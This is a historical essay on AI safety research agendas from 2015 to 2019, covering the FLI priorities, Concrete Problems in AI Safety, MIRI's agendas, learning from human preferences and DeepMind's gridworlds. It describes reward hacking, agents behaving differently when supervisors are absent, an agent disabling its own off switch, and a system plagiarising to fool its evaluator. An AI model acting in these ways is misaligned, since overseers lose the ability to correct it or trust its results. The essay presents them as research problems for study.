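The Future of Life Institute's agenda was much broader. In January 2015 the institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", and circulated an open letter there. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and referred readers to a separate document for examples. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, wrote this document with Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute and the physicist Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president. They drew on suggestions from people at the conference. *AI Magazine* published the document later that year as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. By the time of the online edition (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the letter had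 more than 8,000 signatures.

The signatories included the founders of the AI company DeepMind and three leading researchers on neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Tegmark had wanted common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people who thought the press had exaggerated the danger. Open Philanthropy could not tell how many signatories thought loss of control over AI was worth researching, but it took the letter as a reason for concern either way. It gave weight to the opinion of any who did, and if the others had signed without comment, that suggested that experts well placed to examine the question were not doing so. The second inference is weaker, because people also sign long lists when they see an item as harmless.

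Much of the document's short-term part is about economics and law. Russell and colleagues asked which jobs machines would take over and in what order, whether governments could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, and who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes. They wrote that carmakers might face 20,000 lawsuits even if self-driving cars halved the 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States. The rest of the short-term part covers computer science, under the headings of verification, validity, security and control. The long-term part uses the same four headings for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

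Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Engineers had already done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, giving a strong guarantee against crashes. Proof is harder for a robot because its designers only partly know its surroundings. Russell and colleagues' long-term goal was to verify systems that repeatedly modify themselves, and they cited MIRI's work on the Löbian obstacle.

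Validity is the question of whether those properties are the right ones. According to the document, a verification theorem has this form, where φ is a set of assumptions and ψ a set of requirements:

*If the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ.*

A system with such a proof can still cause harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is not what people wanted. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible can empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. A proof cannot reveal this mistake because there is no formal definition of "desirable" against which to check ψ.

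Security means keeping out people who would manipulate the system, for instance through software flaws like the Heartbleed bug of 2014. In the long term the threat might come from the AI itself, so Russell and colleagues also wanted research on "containers" to confine it. Control means that people can still correct a system once it is running. Short-term research on control includes how a self-driving car should hand over to its driver, and long-term research includes how to build corrigible systems, which do not resist being switched off.

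All of MIRI's topics appear in the long-term part of Russell and colleagues' agenda. Vingean reflection comes under verification, corrigibility under control, and the other four under validity. The arrangement differs from MIRI's because Russell and colleagues sorted problems by how a system might fail, while Soares and Fallenstein sorted them by what its designers would need to understand. Program verification, which MIRI had left to others, comes first among the headings. MIRI was choosing work for its own staff and Russell and colleagues were addressing all of computer science, so there was no real dispute about the value of program verification.

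The institute also issued a longer companion, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which credited MIRI's agenda and a list by Muehlhauser among its sources. It added a chapter on forecasting and split some entries into smaller ones. Confining an AI, for example, became separate questions about software, hardware and psychology. The survey said that some of its questions would probably prove less useful than others and that it had probably missed important ones. It invited grant applicants to propose topics it had not covered.

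### The grant competition

The money for those grants came from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who attended the conference and then gave the institute $10 million for research. Most of it was to go to technical work on AI, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015) in Cambridge, which he advised. The institute planned to spend about $6 million in the first round. About 300 teams applied, requesting about $100 million in total. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought promising proposals would otherwise go unfunded. In July, Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015) announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over three years.

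The winning projects were as varied as the priorities document. Three would develop ways for AI systems to learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University would make systems explain their decisions, and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University would develop systems that detect anomalies. Fallenstein won a grant for MIRI's research on superintelligent systems. Other teams would study the economic effects of AI and human control over weapons. The largest grant went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy research. The Oxford Martin School announced the grant in *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*.

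GiveWell called the grants the first explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Tegmark went further in an interview (Carrier Management, 2015), saying that all previous investment had gone into making systems more intelligent and that this was the first in managing the technology wisely. That was too strong, since MIRI alone had raised over $1.2 million in 2014.

The competition could have attracted more mainstream academics. Some applicants could not tell which research was eligible. The institute advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. GiveWell suspected that the pressure on budgets contributed both to these withdrawals and to deep learning being somewhat under-represented among the winners. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers,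 later became the basis of most advanced AI.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment and Steinhardt's essay

Open Philanthropy, which then published on GiveWell's website, set out its view of the field in August 2015 in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. It repeated the headings of the Future of Life Institute's agenda, which it called "very broad, and open to multiple possible interpretations". It noted that MIRI's research involved more mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy than most work in machine learning. It did not choose between the two approaches. It listed which kinds of technical research were most important for reducing the risk as a question for further investigation, and returned to that question the next year with a review of MIRI's papers.

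Open Philanthropy was also unsure whether loss of control over AI or deliberate misuse was the greater danger. Amodei, one of its scientific advisers, said that advanced AI might be able to manage a country's military operations. If one nation merely expected another to gain such a system, that might upset nuclear deterrence. He thought this might be one of the most serious, least studied and hardest to address risks. Open Philanthropy understood that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not concentrated on risks of this kind. Any ranking of technical problems depends on which danger is greater, because a machine that obeys its operators perfectly gives no protection against operators who mean harm.

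The assessment included a list of promising research areas from Amodei, by then at the AI laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu, and Steinhardt, still at Stanford. They wanted machine learning systems to learn values, so that programmers would not have to write them in by hand. They wanted better calibration, so that a system reporting 90% confidence is right nine times out of ten. They also wanted better user interfaces, and systems whose decisions people can understand and whose performance holds up when the context changes. Researchers could have tested all of these except value learning on the systems of 2015, and none of them depends on a theory of ideal agents.

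Steinhardt explained his own position more fully in an essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015). He thought AI deserved as much care as engineers give to a bridge, and that machine learning did not yet meet even this standard. Its models were opaque, fragile and hard to divide into separate parts, and nobody could predict when one would work in a new setting. He cited a program that identified names in text with 92% accuracy on one dataset but 58% on another that looked similar.

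He then tentatively concluded that, in the long term, AI needs precautions beyond those of ordinary engineering. A bridge has only a few tasks, and engineers can assess it by a few well-understood properties, such as the strength of its steel. Nobody had a comparable list of properties for an AI meant to do almost anything. Such a system might also improve too quickly for its makers to proceed by trial and error.

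Steinhardt also argued that machines acquire knowledge more easily than values, because failed predictions reveal false beliefs but not mistaken values. Yudkowsky had told him much the same in 2013, but Steinhardt then thought the failure Yudkowsky described was implausible. By 2015 the two agreed more about the danger, but they still recommended different research.

The essay proposes work on value learning, learning from weak evidence, formal verification, transparency and particular risks such as cyberattacks. The list that Steinhardt and Amodei gave Open Philanthropy omits verification but includes calibration and user interfaces. Neither list was meant to be complete, so the difference is hardly a disagreement, but it suggests that people were still choosing their entries loosely. Steinhardt called MIRI's agenda and the Future of Life Institute's each a big step in the right direction,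 though he did not necessarily endorse either. He wanted each group to justify its choice of problems so that others could argue with it.

### How a machine should learn human values

All these lists include the problem of how a machine should learn human values, and their authors agreed that programmers could not simply write the values down. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a utility function that captures a body of law. Even a literal translation was far beyond anyone's ability, and it would work badly because legislators rely on people to apply the law flexibly and bring their own values to it.

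The paper also mentioned the same technique, inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and the machine looks for behaviour that earns a high score. The inverse method starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The machine must assume something about how well the person pursues her goals, because otherwise it could explain any action as a failed attempt at any goal.

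Suppose a kitchen robot watches Marta, who wants to eat less sugar for her health but eats cake every night. If the robot assumes that she nearly always acts in her own best interest, it will conclude that she values cake above health and bake another. The authors would have looked for the fault in different places.

Steinhardt treated this as a problem in statistics. People are often wrong about what they value and often act against it, so their reports and their behaviour both contain systematic errors. He wanted to know what assumptions would guarantee that a learning method recovers something it observes only indirectly, in this case the preference behind Marta's lapses.

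Russell and colleagues thought inverse reinforcement learning might be viable, but they also suggested methods that make other assumptions about human psychology, and methods inspired by how people acquire ethical values. A researcher following the first suggestion might give the robot a model of a person with a weak will and see whether it understood Marta better.

Soares and Fallenstein called inverse reinforcement learning a good start that left many questions open. The technique describes a person's goals in terms of what she observes, but Marta cares about her health, not just about seeing good test results. The robot would have to find "health" in its own model of the world and keep track of it as the model changed. The diamond-maker had the same problem with carbon.

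Soares and Fallenstein also worried that a set of examples can leave some distinctions unsettled. A machine that learned from scenes of happy and suffering people might build cheerful puppets, much like the AI in Yudkowsky's example that produces smiling faces. They wanted the machine to detect unsettled distinctions and ask its operators about them.

A working system might need all of these proposals, and success with one would not have solved the problems the others addressed. A theorem about recovering preferences from flawed behaviour would not give the robot a stable concept of health, and a theory of concepts would not let it identify which of Marta's actions were lapses. The grant panel funded value learning projects led by Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano, each with a different approach. GiveWell hoped that these early attempts would later be useful to people working on more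 advanced systems.

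## Safety restated as problems in machine learning, 2016

In June 2016 Steinhardt, Amodei and four other researchers made the engineering case for safety research in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper described five research problems in machine learning and proposed experiments on each. The six researchers worked at Google Brain (Google's deep learning group), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One of them, Paul Christiano, had support from the Future of Life Institute's grant programme for his work on the paper.

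"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers only accidents, which exclude deliberate misuse. In an accident, a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful results that nobody expected. The cause may be a badly chosen objective function (the formula the system is trained to maximise), carelessness about how the system learns, or some other mistake in building it.

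"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. In the first group, which includes negative side effects and reward hacking, the designer writes down the wrong objective, so even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm. In the second, the designer knows the right objective, or could find it by asking someone, but checking it often is impractical. Supervising a system under that limit is the problem of scalable oversight. In the third, which includes safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift, the objective is right but the system makes bad decisions because it has learned from too little data or the wrong data.

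### Five ways for a cleaning robot to fail

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot's reward depends only on cleaning, it may cause a negative side effect, such as knocking over a vase because that is the quickest way past.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could disable its own vision. One rewarded for each mess it cleans could make new messes, like the vacuum cleaner in Russell and colleagues' agenda. Amodei and colleagues argued that such failures have general causes, not only mistakes by individual designers. One cause is that the robot can observe the office only through imperfect sensors. Another is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The robot normally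 uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if its designer rewards it for using bleach, it can earn the reward without cleaning by pouring the bleach down the drain.

Amodei and colleagues' evidence included the evolved circuit that became a radio, which Soares and Fallenstein had also cited. They thought the subject had been too theoretical and wanted experiments that would provoke the behaviour. They proposed simulated worlds in which an agent can distort its own perceptions, to test which training methods would still get the real task done. They also suggested trip wires, which are weaknesses that designers plant and monitor so they can detect a system that exploits one. They warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and do something less obvious.

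"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates scalable oversight with an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and cannot ask the staff about every object it finds. The best judge of its work might be a user who had spent a few hours inspecting the office, but nobody can do that for every attempt the robot makes in training, so it has to learn mostly from signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. The paper proposes studying this problem by letting an agent see its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, then evaluating it on all of them. In a first experiment, the agent might see its reward on a random 10% of attempts at balancing a pole, to test whether it learns nearly as fast as when it sees every reward. The next experiments would use Atari video games.

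Safe exploration is about the experiments a system tries while it learns. The robot should try out new ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, which works as long as only a few things can go wrong and they know all of them. Those conditions are unlikely to hold for a system that runs a power grid. One alternative is to let a system experiment freely only where it can do little damage, as a drone can when it is high enough for someone to take over before it crashes.

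Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. A robot that has never encountered a pet might try to wash one with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that often performs well in new conditions and also knows when it is performing badly. One standard approach assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. With x for the input, y for the answer, p₀ for the training conditions and p* for the conditions of use, the assumption is:

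*p₀(y | x) = p\*(y | x)*

Engineers can then give each training example a weight of p\*(x)/p₀(x). For instance, if noisy recordings make up 1% of a speech system's training data but 50% of its input in use, each noisy recording gets a weight of 50. A few recordings may then determine the result, making it unreliable. The assumption also cannot be tested, so a system that depends on it can fail without warning.

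### Side effects in numbers

Designers can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but they cannot list everything in a building that it might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment. The difficulty is in defining "change".

A robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room. The direct route breaks a vase, and going round it takes extra time, which costs 1 point. Meanwhile a colleague comes in, opens a window and moves a chair. The robot could undo both of her changes, at the cost of another point's worth of time. Let s₀ be the state of the room at the start and sᵢ its present state, and let the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) be the number of objects that are not as they were at the start. The robot loses 2 points for each of them:

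*score = 10 − time − 2 × d(sᵢ, s₀)*

| What the robot does | No penalty | Compared with the start | Compared with standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the direct route and breaks the vase | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Goes round the vase | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Goes round, then shuts the window and puts the chair back | 8 | 6 | 2 |

With no penalty, the robot breaks the vase. With the penalty for distance from the starting state, it spares the vase, but the open window and the moved chair now count against it even though it did not touch them. Its best plan is therefore to close the window and move the chair back. Locking the colleague out beforehand would work equally well if it took no longer. Amodei and colleagues called this approach "very naive", because the agent would resist every source of change, including natural processes and other people's actions.

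The last column uses a better comparison. Its penalty measures how much the room differs from how it would have been if the robot had followed a passive policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as standing still. The colleague would have opened the window and moved the chair anyway, so the robot gets no penalty for these changes, but it would lose 4 points for undoing them. It therefore goes round the vase and leaves her alone.

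But it can be hard to say what a passive policy is. If the robot is already carrying a heavy box, stopping suddenly may mean dropping it. If the box would land on the vase, the vase is broken in the room used for comparison, so the robot loses 2 points for keeping the real vase intact and nothing for breaking it. Amodei and colleagues suggested replacing the passive policy with one known to be safe but not very effective, and improving on it.

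The choice of distance matters too. A spinning fan is constant if the description of the room includes only that the fan is on, but always changing if it includes the position of the blades. The count in the example is also flawed because it gives a moved chair the same weight as a broken vase.

Another idea was to limit the robot's influence, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water there. Empowerment, a measure from information theory, is roughly how much an agent's choice of actions can determine what happens next. By this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the only choices are to press it or not. A penalty on empowerment could also lead the robot to smash the vase now, to remove the option of breaking it later. Amodei and colleagues presented all these proposals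 as preliminary.

### Why the paper left out superintelligence

Public discussion of AI accidents had concentrated on extreme cases, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues thought that researchers could discuss accidents productively without these cases, and that raising them could lead to imprecise speculation. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described the five problems as minor at the time but said they would matter for future systems. Amodei and colleagues considered the risk of larger accidents harder to gauge, and recommended an approach that would stay relevant as systems became more powerful.

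Restating safety in terms of machine learning let people who disagreed about superintelligence work on the same problems. Yudkowsky, Steinhardt and Amodei had argued in 2013 about whether a method that works on present systems would still work on a far more capable one, and the restatement did not settle this. An experiment with a pole-balancing program can show that a method fails, but a successful result would not have reassured Yudkowsky about far more capable systems.

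The paper's "Related Efforts" section places MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in a "futurist community" concerned with the long-term implications of AI. It credits MIRI with studying some of the same issues, "albeit at a more philosophical level", and says that this community had not focused much on modern machine learning. Engineers working on the safety of physical systems had formally verified the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but such proofs were often not feasible for machine learning. The paper lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems that were urgent and promising but outside its scope, a boundary that critics later disputed.

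Transparency and misuse were among the topics left out of the five problems, although both had mattered a good deal to Amodei in his earlier discussions with Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy. Their absence is therefore weak evidence of how important he thought they were. The paper lists accident problems that were ready for experiments and does not rank the dangers of AI.

The first reactions were warm. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone in setting concrete research objectives. Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an article with the same title as the paper, recommended it as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. Both had ties to the paper, since Krakovna had commented on it in detail before publication and four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy.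 Karnofsky had also said in 2013 that he wanted safety research to wait until people could experiment on real AI, and the paper listed experiments to run.

### MIRI's second agenda

MIRI was moving towards machine learning at the same time. In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that half its team would spend at least a year on a new question, which was what would follow if techniques like current machine learning led to AGI. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues published the resulting agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in July. Jessica Taylor, who led the project, explained its assumptions in the MIRI talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She supposed that future systems would resemble more powerful versions of current ones, that AGI might arrive within a couple of decades, and that building systems for limited tasks, such as curing cancer, would be a good idea.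 She was not confident that all three were true, but thought them plausible enough to deserve attention.

The agenda has eight topics. The last column of the table follows a chart in MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which compares the agendas.

| Topic | Question | Closest of the five problems |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | How can a system notice that its training data do not settle a new case? | Distributional shift |
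| Robust human imitation | How can a system reliably imitate a person doing a difficult task? | None |
| Informed oversight | How can a system help a supervisor to judge its work? | Scalable oversight |
| Generalizable environmental goals | How can a system aim at a state of the world, and not at what its sensors report? | Reward hacking |
| Conservative concepts | How can a system asked for a sandwich avoid making a tiny or toxic one? | None |
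| Impact measures | How can a system reach its goal with few side effects? | Negative side effects |
| Mild optimization | How can a system stop once it has done well enough? | None |
| Averting instrumental incentives | How can designers remove a system's reasons to deceive people or compete for resources? | None |

None of the eight topics corresponds to safe exploration. Neither 2016 list includes a counterpart to decision theory, logical uncertainty or Vingean reflection, three of the topics in MIRI's 2014 agenda.

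Taylor and colleagues said that ambiguity posed the same technical challenge as distributional shift, but they set a higher standard for a solution. They illustrated the problem with an old story about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network had learned to detect brightness. A system that uses KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning keeps every hypothesis that has done well so far, answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. It would ask about a sunny picture of an American tank, because the hypotheses "Soviet tanks" and "bright pictures" give different answers. Under certain conditions, such a system needs to ask only a limited number of questions and makes no serious errors, which is the kind of guarantee Taylor and colleagues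 had in mind. One condition is that the hypotheses it considers include a correct one. Efficient versions existed only for very simple sets of hypotheses.

The two lists also treat oversight differently. Amodei and colleagues were concerned with feedback that takes a supervisor a long time to give. Taylor and colleagues worried that a supervisor could be wrong even with plenty of time. For example, a system rewarded for writing good stories might plagiarise one, since copying a story is easier than detecting the copying. They considered having the system list the works it drew on in a report with each story, but did not know what a report should contain to expose kinds of cheating nobody had thought of.

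Taylor and colleagues raised another objection to the passive comparison for side effects. If a system builds a house for someone, she will live in it, and her life will differ from what it would have been if the system had done nothing. The system could reduce its penalty by building the house and keeping her out. They suggested treating whatever follows causally from reaching the goal as probably intended. They admitted that this is imperfect, since a collapse caused by the house's design would also be treated as probably intended.

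Mild optimization was meant to help if such a penalty failed. Telling a system to accept any plan that is good enough can fail. If the target is a 99.9% chance of producing 1,234,567 paper clips, a plan to make as many as physically possible also passes, and it might be the first plan the system considers. Taylor had proposed a "quantilizer", which picks at random from, say, the best 1% of possible actions. It is safe only if the designers start with a range of actions where a random choice from the top is likely to do the job and unlikely to do harm, and nobody had a general way to find such a range.

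Four of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* closely resemble problems in MIRI's agenda. Taylor said in her talk that researchers could be more confident when relatively independent approaches reached similar conclusions. These two approaches were not very independent, since Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, had supplied many of the initial ideas for MIRI's topics, and Amodei and Olah had contributed some. The groups still differed over where to start. MIRI said that its 2014 agenda started with the least understood long-term problems, and that *Concrete Problems* started with the problems most applicable to existing systems. MIRI planned to divide its time about equally between its two agendas. In August, MIRI (2016) forecast modest progress on the new one.

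### Learning from human preferences

The experiment on scalable oversight came within a year. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents without giving them a reward function. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned to predict these choices. The agent learned to maximise the predicted reward, which produced new clips for the person to compare.

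If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the predictor gives to the two clips, the basic model of the person's choice is:

*P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)*

With equal rewards, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen, and with rewards of 2 and 1, the first has about a 73% chance. Chess ratings use the same principle to turn a difference in points into a chance of winning. Training adjusts the predictor until its probabilities fit the choices people made. The calculation also includes a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

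They tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions, which they hid from the agents that learned from people's choices. On the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents improved substantially on most of them, but the agent trained by people never beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so the games can be compared only roughly.

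The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function. The robot learned from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. About five hours of labelling for an Atari game would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

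When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the predictor learned only part of the true reward. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. *Concrete Problems* had listed training a fixed reward function in advance as a possible defence against reward hacking, with a warning that it might create other weaknesses. The Pong behaviour was one such weakness, and because of it people had to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changed.

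The method allowed much more training from the same amount of human judgement, which is a large part of scalable oversight, and developers later applied it to language models. It did not address Taylor and colleagues' example of the plagiarist. Anyone can recognise a backflip in a two-second clip, so the experiment could not show what happens when an evaluator cannot tell which of two pieces of work is better.

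### The AI Safety Gridworlds

By November 2017 researchers had several lists of safety problems to choose from. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) wrote that the field "still lacks a general consensus on its research problems". To make the discussion more concrete, the DeepMind researchers turned eight problems into small tests. In each test, an agent moves around a grid of at most ten squares by ten. Many grids have a goal square worth 50 points, and the agent normally loses 1 point per step.

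Every grid has a reward function R, which the agent sees, and a performance function R*, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers want. If the two differ, Leike and colleagues called the problem a specification problem. They put safe interruption, side effects, absent supervisors and reward gaming (their name for reward hacking) in this class. If R and R* are the same, it is a robustness problem, in which the agent has to earn the reward despite interference. This class contains self-modification, distributional shift, adversaries and safe exploration. Four of the paper's eight problems come from *Concrete Problems*. Leike and colleagues left out scalable oversight and interpretability because these were harder to express as grids, and said that they did not consider them unimportant.

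In the grid for side effects, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shorter route pushes the box somewhere the agent cannot move it back from, while the longer route avoids this. The hidden score deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Leike and colleagues pointed out that comparing the world to one in which the agent does nothing has another problem, because an agent might achieve its goal and then undo the result. In the earlier example, the robot could deliver its box, keep the 10 points and then carry the box back. If it lost one more point for the extra time, it would score 8 instead of 7.

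Leike and colleagues trained two recent reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid. They repeated the training 20 times and discarded the worst quarter. Both algorithms pushed the box where they could not retrieve it. On a grid where taking a shortcut loses 30 points only if a supervisor is present, both took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. In a boat race, they went back and forth over one square to collect points without finishing the course. When their job was to water tomatoes, they put a bucket over their heads, which made every plant look watered. A2C learned to press a button that disabled its off switch. Rainbow ignored the button, as theory predicted, but only after the researchers had slightly changed how it learned from interrupted actions.

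Both algorithms also did badly on the robustness tests. When the researchers moved a bridge over lava by one square after training, both behaved erratically, and in some runs the agent went straight into the lava. On an island where the agent had to stay out of the water, both learned to reach the goal but stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning.

Leike and colleagues said the failures on specification were no surprise, because neither algorithm could pursue a score it could not see. They argued that the test was still fair because real reward functions will often be incomplete in this way, and an agent could still do well if, for example, it preferred reversible actions or had learned from human feedback what people want. The results show that even very simple programs display the problems on these lists, but they give little indication of how hard the problems are to solve.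 A program that passed every test might merely have been designed around these particular grids.

Leike and colleagues also used their two classes to argue that specification should probably have a higher priority than robustness in safety research. An agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems because doing so earns it more reward, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. Yudkowsky had reasoned in much the same way about false beliefs and wrong goals in 2013. The argument is weaker where mistakes are serious, because an agent with an incentive to learn can still do harm while learning. Both algorithms, for example, entered the water during training although they had an incentive to stay out of it.

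## A funder compares research agendas, 2016 to 2019

In 2015 Open Philanthropy declined to choose between MIRI's mathematics and research closer to machine learning. A year later it had to decide how much to give MIRI, which meant judging whether agent foundations was the right set of problems.

### The review of 2016

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Three were finished papers, one was a draft, and one had not yet been written up. All five were in highly reliable agent design, the core of agent foundations. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with how a system can reason about systems like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, partly to see what additional researchers might contribute.

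Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, all co-authors of *Concrete Problems*. Two advisers and one or two outsiders reviewed each of the four written works. The outsiders came from a group of seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed the unwritten result, which MIRI had asked them to keep confidential. Dewey, who had helped write the Future of Life Institute's priorities document, now ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. He also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer.

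Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the two groups different questions. The outsiders judged whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and what they added to the understanding of reasoners that cannot work out everything their knowledge implies. The advisers judged how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and how much doing more of this work would reduce the risk from AI.

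One of the papers, "Inductive Coherence", deals with logical uncertainty about questions such as whether the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7. A sensible person would put the chance at about one in ten, but under standard probability theory it must be 0 or 1. The paper describes a program M that takes a number n and a claim f and returns a probability, M(n, f). As n grows, the probabilities converge and become consistent with the logical relations between claims.

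In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer objected that the program's running time is doubly exponential in n. If it needs 2^(2^n) steps, for example, it takes about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and 18 billion billion when n is 6. The reviewer also suspected that no general method could tell how close an early answer is to the final one. Soares, MIRI's executive director, answered the reviews point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He wrote that no computer could run the existing theories of ideal learning, so he took "doubly exponential" to mean mainly "computable", which he considered progress.

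Reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results of a paper on learning from delayed feedback in a day or two. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had built a way for a theorem-proving program to reason about its own proofs. The paper's outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. In their discussion, the advisers suggested that the five results together matched what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

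The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, but they disagreed about its value. One called the Fallenstein and Kumar paper "fairly typical" of safety research in its promise, saying that its assumptions were somewhat less plausible than usual but that the case for its relevance was much stronger if they held. Another rated it "less promising than usual", expecting future systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

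Soares had written down his predictions beforehand. He gave a 60% chance that outsiders would find "Inductive Coherence" middling, which was about right, but only a 10% chance that they would like the Fallenstein and Kumar paper. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the delayed-feedback result incorrect. A reviewer then found several problems in its proofs. Soares admitted that the main proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

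MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, their verdict is weak evidence about its progress, but anyone could use the same argument to excuse a bad review. Open Philanthropy recorded the warning and said it had found no compelling alternative. Yudkowsky objected to using difficulty as a measure. He expected that techniques fit for a real AI would have very simple cores, which a reviewer would think anyone could have found, and that a hard proof was a sign of MIRI "flailing around". His objection is a good reason to discount the scores for difficulty, but not the advisers' doubts about relevance.

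Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It was unsure of its own assessment, and it valued having some researchers who looked for ways that standard approaches could fail. It credited MIRI with an early and detailed description of the problem of aligning AI with human values, and hoped that the new machine learning agenda would produce better work. It also wanted to pay MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review. But it thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

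### Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Dewey published his own reasoning, with a warning that parts of it were very likely mistaken. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for highly reliable agent design. None persuaded them or seemed to capture MIRI's views well, so he fell back on a simpler case:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once these are capable enough.
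2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers without such an account are therefore likely to cause a catastrophe, and should start by developing one.

This case depends on the general value of understanding when nobody can foresee every danger, so it does not need to show how, say, a gap in decision theory would lead to disaster. Dewey compared MIRI's work to basic science, which had often uncovered important truths nobody could have predicted. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic.

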